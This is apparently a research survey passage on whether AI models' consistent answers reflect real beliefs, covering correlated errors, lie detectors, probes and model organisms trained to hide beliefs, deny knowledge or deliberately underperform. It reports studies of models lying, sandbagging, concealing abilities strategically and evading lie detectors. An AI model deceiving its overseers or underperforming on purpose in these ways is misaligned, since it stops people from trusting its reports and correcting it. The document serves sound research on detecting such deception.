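Consistency can also be measured in a model's actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents that could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each attempted 200 questions ten times, 8,000 runs in total. The questions required combining facts from several passages. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

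Depending on the model, accuracy was 82 to 87% on consistent questions and 41 to 65% on inconsistent ones. Much of this gap was due to difficulty, since an easy question tends to lead to the same short search each time. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude.

The results were much worse on the 36 hardest questions, where the four models averaged less than 40% correct. Of the 144 pairs of a model and a hard question, 61 were consistent, and the scoring program marked the most common answer wrong in 52 of those. About 30% of the 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 real errors, or about 60% of the consistent pairs.

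Mehta selected these questions because models rarely answered them correctly, so most answers had to be wrong, whether consistent or not. A high error rate among consistent answers therefore doesn't show that consistency is a bad sign on hard questions. Under the original scoring, three of the four models were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate when consistent than when inconsistent. Under a looser score based on shared words, all four were 9 to 16 points more accurate when consistent, although their consistent answers were still wrong more often than right.

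Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes, such as a bad first search, that commit an agent to the wrong path. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models, which reached 87 to 88% accuracy but left 38 to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy barely changed.

Claude was the most consistent of the four models and Llama the least. When the majority answer was wrong, Claude was consistent on 61% of questions and Llama on 25%. As in the study by Tan and colleagues, the more consistent model made fewer errors in total, but repeated sampling would reveal a smaller share of them.

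### Where shared errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training, but they did not test what causes them. A model trained to predict text will learn a popular mistake if most of the relevant text repeats it. For example, if nearly every page that mentions the Great Wall of China and space says that astronauts can see the wall from the Moon, the model may put nearly all its probability on that claim.

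Human feedback can add biases too. Raters tend to reward answers that sound fluent, confident and agreeable, and they cannot penalise a mistake they also believe. Training on their ratings may make a model more likely to give the answer they prefer in every sample, even when it is wrong.

A cue in the prompt can also lead a model to repeat a wrong answer, because the cue is present each time the prompt is sampled. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested a wrong option, the small model SmolLM3-3B abandoned its correct answer every time. It also accepted every correct suggestion, so it was simply following the user. Gemma3-4B was more sensitive to authority, giving up a correct answer 36.5 percentage points more often when told that an expert or textbook disagreed than when the user only expressed doubt.

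Many models seem to share some biases. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at about two million.

The choice of a second check depends on what caused the error. Removing the user's suggestion from the prompt would expose an error that depends on it, but not a misconception learned from the training text. Comparing answers with another model might not expose that misconception either, because a model trained on similar text might share it.

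### When different models make the same mistake

In the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

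Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two unrelated models might often choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. For 38 models on ten sets of tests, the remaining excess agreement averaged about 0.14, where 0 is the level expected from unrelated models and 1 is the maximum.

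That correction is right for judging how similar two models are, but it should not reassure someone who uses agreement as evidence of truth. Two models that independently choose the same plausible wrong option still agree on a false answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

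Scoring mistakes can exaggerate how often models fail the same questions, because an error in the answer key causes every model that answered correctly to be marked wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation between the results of models from six companies fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after rescoring. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 41 questions, but the correlation was positive before and after rescoring.

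These rates measure something different from the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and the models wrote their own answers, so many more wrong answers were possible. A second model can therefore catch many errors even if the two models often give the same answer when both are wrong.

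Shared errors also affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

### How much are ten dependent answers worth?

Ten people who read the same mistaken newspaper report are not ten witnesses to the event. Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlapping evidence is worth. Suppose n answers are numerical estimates, each equal to the truth plus an error. Let the errors average zero and have the same variance v, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The average of the n answers then has an error variance of

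v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n.

The average of m independent answers has an error variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that would be as accurate as the n dependent ones:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent answers. Collecting more answers never raises the total above 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, because averaging cancels only the error that the answers do not share.

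A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Any group of forecasters would show some correlation, because an event that nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction. The table applies the formula to three measured cases.

| Answers | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent answers | Limit with unlimited answers |
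|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models on multiple-choice questions (Nee and colleagues) | 0.285 | 2.58 | 3.51 |
| Three models on forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.771 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Thirty samples from one small model on rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of 2.5 million answers also shows where the correlation comes from. On any one question, a model's samples varied independently around its typical answer, but that typical answer was usually off, and every sample included the same error. Thirty samples therefore give a very precise estimate of the model's typical answer but almost no extra information about the correct one. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%.

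The study also found that discussion can make copies of a model agree without making them much more accurate. When five copies saw one another's answers and revised their own over two further rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

The formula assumes that the answers share no bias and that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other. If the answers tend to err in the same direction, as most of these models did by guessing too high, averaging does not remove that bias. Models also differ in accuracy and in how correlated they are, and better answers should count for more. Among the seven models that Nee and colleagues compared, the best was right 95.3% of the time, while the most common answer was right only 88.6% of the time.

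For yes/no questions the formula is only a rough guide. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, so that one answer favours the truth by 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Suppose also that a single cause, itself right 70% of the time, determines all ten answers with probability 0.8, and that the answers are otherwise independent. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.8. The probability that all ten are right is

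0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.566,

and the probability that all ten are wrong is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.240.

Ten matching answers favour the truth by only 2.36 to 1, barely more than a single answer does. Ten independent matching answers would favour it by about 4,800 to 1.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models' errors cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of the first two are independent. If the third is wrong exactly when one of the other two is wrong and the other is right, the three never fail together. If it is instead wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. Every pair's errors have a correlation of zero in both cases.

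Chen also measured the gap in practice. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on about 2%. The count is small, but it suggests that the formula can understate the risk that every model fails at once.

### False belief or habit of output?

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it believes it, or only because something about the prompt or the answer format makes that output likely. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case of the second. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the team had made the other half invalid with a single edit to each, usually one that reversed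 its meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was wrong on all 600 of the invalid arguments.

The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the margin was larger for a randomly chosen valid conclusion than for a randomly chosen invalid one 89% of the time. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

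If the model had firmly believed that the 600 invalid conclusions followed, moving the cut-off should not have separated them from the valid ones. Its consistent "yes" answers look more like a bias towards that word. Repeating the question would not have revealed this bias, but a negation check would have, because the model usually accepted both a conclusion and its opposite.

A model can also repeat a factual error while containing information about the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a probe trained with labels to score the sampled answers and the correct one. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

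A probe can extract information that a model does not use, so the probe's results don't show that the models believed those correct answers. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe on the activations does. Gekhman's team showed that the probe ranked answers better than the models' output probabilities did, but not that the models relied on the information it found.

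The results of Tan and colleagues, however, suggest that self-consistent errors are not usually habits that mask a correct belief. If they were, a probe for truth should detect them about as easily as other errors, but its score fell from 89% to 75%. The activations for many repeated errors apparently resemble those for correct answers, as they would if the model believed the errors. But the probe may have been tracking confidence or familiarity, which would also be high for a popular misconception.

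Changing the form of the answer can help distinguish a bias towards "yes" from a false belief. If the model has to choose between two written statements, the bias should weaken or disappear, but a false belief should still lead it to the same wrong claim. A false belief should also affect related answers, as with the model that put a town in the wrong country and then worked out the wrong currency. Even then, the model might be lying, since a careful liar would give the wrong currency too.

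## Can a model give consistent answers that it does not believe?

A model can keep repeating a falsehood that it would correct in other circumstances. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, instructed GPT-3.5 to lie and then questioned it about its lies. It reaffirmed them in more than 80% of cases without being told to defend them. Lying is only one of several ways a model's consistent answers can differ from its beliefs.

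### Four explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a model can multiply, but answers "54" to every wording of "What is 7 × 8?" At least four things could explain this.

| Explanation | Example | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a role | The prompt casts the model as a schoolboy who is bad at maths | Telling the model to stop playing the part |
| Following an instruction to lie | The prompt tells the model to answer wrongly | Removing the instruction |
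| A trained response with no belief behind it | Training taught the model to give wrong answers to users called Alice | Changing the user's name |
| Strategic concealment | The model hides its ability because it expects a high score to prevent its release | Changing what it expects a high score to lead to |

Rewording the question doesn't change the role, the instruction, the user's name or the motive, so the answer stays the same in all four cases.

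Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals to tell a trained response from strategic concealment. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the likelier explanation. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards.

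The distinction is hard to apply to models. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to get round the penalty, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, and either could produce the same summaries.

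Role-play is also hard to tell from lying. In a test called MASK, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. A novelist who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to fool the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person behind such prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

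Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that everything a chatbot says is role-play, so a model never literally lies but can only play a character who does. Their argument concerns models trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear how far it applies after further training. They still think repeated sampling can distinguish different kinds of falsehood. Invented answers vary from one sample to the next, while outdated ones stay the same, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final keeps naming France as world champions.

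A deceptive character's answer may stay the same too, but Shanahan and colleagues expect it to change with the listener. In their example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. Buyer A knows only the car's mileage, and buyer B knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations will get contradictory answers and expose the deception.

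### When a new context changes the belief

The car dealer test works because the two conversations differ only in what the buyer could check, and neither gives the dealer new evidence about the car. Changing a model's context in other ways may change what it believes, in which case contradictory answers don't show that it lied.

Smith and colleagues found a likely example when they told Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the MASK prompts, "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it identify itself correctly. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false statement was sincere. This is plausible, because a model has little other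 evidence in a conversation about which company built it, but very persistent role-play would look much the same.

In their view, questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes in a particular context, provided that its answers stay consistent when the questions are reworded. They warn against assuming that it holds the same belief in another context. Yet if a model is lying consistently in one context, questioning it there may not work, and the researcher has to rely on its answers in other contexts. That requires assuming that the model's beliefs are the same across contexts, which the Qwen example calls into question.

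### Asking follow-up questions

Detectives ask follow-up questions because a liar has to invent more details, any of which may contradict the facts or the rest of the story. Asking a model directly whether it lied is less useful. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", it never admitted to a lie. But they suspected that a model that had just lied would answer other questions differently, even ones unrelated to the lie.

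They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. After each answer, true or false, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions:

- 24 were related to lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?"
- 10 were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia.
- 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.

They reset the conversation before each question so that the replies could not influence one another. A simple classifier then used the pattern of replies to estimate the probability that the original answer was a lie.

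This can work even if the model rarely confesses. *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes asking models whether their previous statement was accurate. On one dataset, lying models said "yes" 73% of the time and honest ones 95%. A "yes" therefore favours honesty by only 0.95 ÷ 0.73, or 1.3 to 1, though the author calls it strong evidence of honesty. A "no" is more informative, favouring a lie by 0.27 ÷ 0.05, or 5.4 to 1. Ten independent "yes" replies at these rates would favour honesty by about 14 to 1, but replies from one model are unlikely to be independent.

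The detector was nearly perfect on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell. It was less accurate in role-played scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. In those scenarios, it rated a random lie as more suspect than a random honest answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the model had agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user, the figure was only 42%. It rose to 74% when the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies themselves.

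The detector seems to pick up whether the model is ready to keep lying. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It gave false alarms when the prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so. It also missed lies when a later instruction told the model to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. A model that lies about one secret and is honest about everything else would be harder to catch. In the scenarios with a reason to lie, the detector did poorly when it used only the factual questions, presumably because a dishonest phone seller has no reason to lie about unrelated facts, such as those about Venezuela.

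### Models trained to keep a secret

An instruction to lie sits in the prompt, where it can affect every later answer. A model that learned to deceive during training might show no such signs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether lie detectors work on both kinds of lie. The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four detectors:

- The first was a probe that reads the model's activations while it gives its answer.
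- The second, a new method, was a probe that reads the activations while the model replies to the question "did you lie?"
- The third was a version of Pacchiardi's method with 50 unrelated questions, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- The fourth was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the whole conversation, including any reasoning the tested model had written before answering.

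The tests of prompted lies used 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a known trait. They trained seven kinds on each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but left out one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently enough. One kind believed that its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately got maths questions wrong, but only in English. Others invented academic citations or subtly promoted themselves over rival models.

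To make each organism, the team took four steps:

1. They wrote instructions describing the secret behaviour and how to deny it.
2. They collected the original model's reasoning and answers while it followed these instructions.
3. They had another model edit the results to fit the intended behaviour more closely.
4. They removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited examples.

The organism's written reasoning gave evidence of what it believed. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée" and "contente". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then did so. The team discarded test answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret belief.

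But the training examples had included such reasoning, so the model might have learned to write "the user is female" as a trained response. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks that made the belief relevant without mentioning it. The gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles disguised as hedge-fund interviews, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. An earlier organism, built by other researchers to believe that its user was a woman, had assumed its user was a man 23% of the time.

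These results make it less likely that the answers are a mere reflex, but they cover only six of the 13 organisms. Even a model with a firm belief about the user's gender would probably score below 100%, because it can often translate a sentence or give advice without using that belief.

The next table shows the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.50.

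| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the organisms.

Part of the fall came from badly placed cut-offs. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. On the organisms, the first probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, even though its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. An earlier result for this kind of probe also depended on the cut-off. Its developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in one role-play test, but the figure fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues corrected what looked like an error in setting the cut-off.

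Training did not cause all of these failures. The team also gave the original Qwen 3.5 model the gender secret in a prompt, with no training. The first probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions scored 0.51, so these two methods failed on this kind of secret even when it came from an instruction. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its failure on the gender organisms.

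### The circularity of verifying a belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies. To label an answer as a lie, they must show that the model believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that the test can therefore include only lies that some existing method can reveal.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its written reasoning reveals 60 of them. Researchers who verify beliefs from the reasoning will keep those 60 and discard the rest. A judge that reads the reasoning could then score 100% while missing the other 40. This is why Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's 0.82 to the way they selected their examples. The judge also depends on the model writing out its reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored 0.95 or more on the two original Qwen models but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without reasoning first.

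The effect on the other detectors is harder to estimate. They did not use the reasoning, so the selection did not directly favour them. But a belief strong enough to appear in the reasoning may also be easier to detect in the activations, and the most important hidden beliefs may be ones that no method detects.

Dropping the requirement to verify beliefs would cause a different problem, because a test could then count a lie detector's correct result as a failure. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms that others had released and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. The developers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). If such a model has only learned to give wrong answers after a cue, a detector that finds no lie may be right.

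Confessions aren't conclusive either, because a model can confess to traits that nobody trained into it. When asked whether it did things such as inventing citations or promoting itself, Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these organisms, gave false confessions in 18 to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for the original Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as the claim that there is a 95% probability that the model does not think it has a certain goal. They consider it more plausible that detectors could help as one of several tools for auditing a model, because a tool that only flags suspicious cases for further checks does not need to be as reliable.

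### What happens inside a model that plays a part

Two studies from 2026 looked at the activations of models playing characters with false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and falsehoods the character would have rejected on the same topics. They used probes to measure how far playing the character moved the period's accepted falsehoods towards "true", on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

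Sturgeon and colleagues also presented a falsehood as the model's own earlier statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The last kind produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. For that row, they used other falsehoods instead of historical errors, and the probe figure is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

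| Training | Shift towards "true" | Falsehoods defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

After the light training, the model spoke fluently as the character but usually gave up the character's errors when challenged, often without dropping the role. It defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. Prompts that assigned a character also changed what the model said much more than they changed the probe readings. These results fit the view that role-play is usually shallow, so a model can speak as Darwin without coming to believe in the aether.

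The deeper training made the model defend the character's errors slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but its probe readings moved less than half as far as the misaligned model's. A model can therefore come to defend falsehoods much more persistently without an equally large change in what its activations suggest it treats as true. But these readings are uncertain evidence of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, and the readings only weakly predicted which falsehoods the lightly trained model would defend.

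von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether probes would flag falsehoods that a model wrote in character. Their characters included a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant. They defined a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and counted any answer that contradicted it as a lie.

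Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and most seemed to work, ranking a random true answer above a random false one 86 to 94% of the time. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned the model a character, while every true one followed the assistant's usual prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney's team fell from 90% to 33%, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that a flat-earther character would regard "the Earth is round" as the lie.

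Some of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then gave the models the right answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". On tests like this, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more truthful. Most probes had learned from examples in which honest answers also followed instructions, so their training did not distinguish honesty from following instructions.

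The team trained a new probe on examples that included correct answers given against instructions. It scored 98% whether or not the character prompts were the same. This is an improvement, but the team designed the probe with these particular confusions in mind and expects to find others. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confusions but scored only 17% when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

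The definition of default belief also assumes that the assistant's view is the model's own. Under this definition, Gemini's claim to be Qwen is a lie, while Smith and colleagues think that Gemini probably believed it. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model believed at the time. That is a good reason to flag the answer, but it doesn't show that the assistant's view is what the model really believes. Consistency can't show this either, because a character the model simulates can be just as consistent.

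### Training that rewards agreement

One common way to train a model to give consistent answers is to have it answer the same question many times and reward every answer that matches the most frequent one. The training does not check whether that answer is correct.

Suppose training rewards a model for giving the most common answer in a sample of its own answers. Asked for the capital of France, the model outputs "Lyon" 40% of the time, "Paris" 35% and "Nice" 25%. In a large sample, "Lyon" will usually be the most common answer and earn the reward. Training then makes "Lyon" more likely, so it is even more likely to be the most common answer in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not the answer is true.

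In practice, the model may learn an easier way to give consistent answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer "0" to science questions regardless of the question. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it reached the correct 68.4 grams in its written reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It gave the same answer on every attempt, so it earned the full reward. If the reasoning reflects what the model believed, the model consistently gave an answer it did not believe.

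Milder cases are harder to spot. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared a model rewarded for agreement on competition maths problems with one trained on the correct answers. Agreement rose much faster in the first model, but accuracy did not rise to match. For this reason, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to answer alike across different prompts, reports a measure of accuracy alongside agreement.

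Rewarding agreement sometimes works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains when majority votes can stand in for checked answers and lists ways they fail. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used other kinds of consistency training to make models less sensitive to irrelevant cues, such as flattery or wording designed to get round safety rules. One version trained the model's outputs to match across prompts, and the other its activations. Both are useful for safety, but afterwards neither matching answers nor matching activations are good evidence of a belief, because training could have produced them directly.

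Bayes' rule shows how much consistency training can weaken matching answers as evidence of belief. In the earlier example, ten matching answers to a yes/no question favoured a real belief over guessing by about 460 to 1. Suppose consistency training raises the probability of ten matching answers to 0.99 for a model with a belief and to 0.8 for one without. The same result would then favour belief by only 0.99 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. A researcher who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which ratio applies.

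Reading a model's activations is only a partial safeguard, because training can also defeat internal readouts. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) acknowledges this limit for a method of finding answers that a model conceals. A model that recognises tests may also answer consistently across them but differently elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues believe nobody has yet studied this problem directly for lie detectors.

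## Does the model rely on the supposed belief when it reasons and acts?

Training can teach a model to repeat an answer, but a model that believes the answer should also use it to draw conclusions and make choices beyond the original question. Suppose Maria says that the last bus home leaves at ten. If she believes it, she should realize that a film ending at half past ten would leave her stranded, and book an earlier showing or take her car. If she books the late film with no other way home, her friends have reason to doubt that she believes what she said, even if she keeps repeating it.

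A researcher can test whether a model relies on a supposed belief by asking it when the last bus leaves and then, in a separate conversation, asking it to plan an evening out that ends with a bus ride home. If the model relies on the belief that the last bus leaves at ten, it should choose a film that ends in time to catch it. A model with only a habit of answering "ten" would give the same answer however the question was worded, but that habit alone would not lead it to choose a suitable film. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires the model to rely on the belief in this way.

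### Changing a premise inside the model

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe finds by changing the model's activations and observing the effects. Their tests included short arguments based on school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The conclusion was either that one of the two answers is correct or that it is incorrect.

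The team used several kinds of probe to find directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. One kind, mass-mean probing, uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the team then shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in seven layers, without changing the text. The probe's probabilities for the conclusions moved as they should, falling by up to about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from the premises and rising for those that contradicted them.

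A correlation could not have shown this. If the direction only predicted the conclusion without influencing it, moving a premise along that direction would have left the conclusion unchanged. On a smaller Llama 2 model, the most accurate probe was logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe with labels, which judged up to 96% of conclusions correctly, compared with 89% for mass-mean probing. Yet moving premises along the direction it found had a smaller effect than moving them along the mass-mean direction.

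In the experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved the premise along a direction in the model's activations, then measured the conclusion along that same direction rather than from the model's output. The result therefore doesn't show whether the change affects what the model does. Marks and Tegmark had earlier provided some evidence that it can, by moving activations along such directions and making models more likely to call a false statement true. But the models were still only answering a direct question, and neither experiment tested whether a model would plan or choose differently.

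Irrelevant text also changed the probes' readings. When the probes were trained on examples without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the reading for the conclusion about as much as the real premise did. Training on examples with premises reduced this effect but did not remove it. Some of the influence of one sentence on the next may therefore have little to do with inference.

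### Stated probabilities and decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the standard of use to behaviour alone. They gave models evidence about a patient and asked them, in separate conversations, to estimate the probability of an illness and to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. Two sets of cases came from real records on heart disease and diabetes, and two came from probability networks that a paediatric specialist had built for fever and crying. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

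The team didn't assume that they knew how bad each model considered a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. Two requirements apply whatever the model's preferences are:

- As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the actions that suit a patient who has the illness.
- Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions should give no further clue about who is really ill.

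A model's stated probability should reflect all the information its decisions use, because a probability can be right on average and still leave some out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having an illness, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. Of those 40, 18 are ill (45%), and of the other 60, 12 are ill (20%). The stated probability is right on average, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But illness was more common among the patients the model diagnosed, so its decisions used information that the stated probability left out.

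Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can test only these two requirements. A model's behaviour could have come from a roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities if and only if the model meets both.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though for most models the amount was small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 to 6% for DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. In nine of the combinations, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the evidence was too weak to distinguish a steady shift from no shift. In the remaining one, Llama's decisions about fever sometimes shifted in the wrong direction.

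These failures don't show that the models were hiding what they believed. If a model's real estimate is 40% but it states 30% in one run and 50% in another, its decision will provide information that a single stated figure doesn't, even though the model is honest. Passing wouldn't prove that a model believes what it states. A model that decided at random would reveal no information through its decisions, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both requirements. The results fit Smolin and Wilder's earlier finding that a capable model's stated probability is a good but incomplete guide to its decisions.

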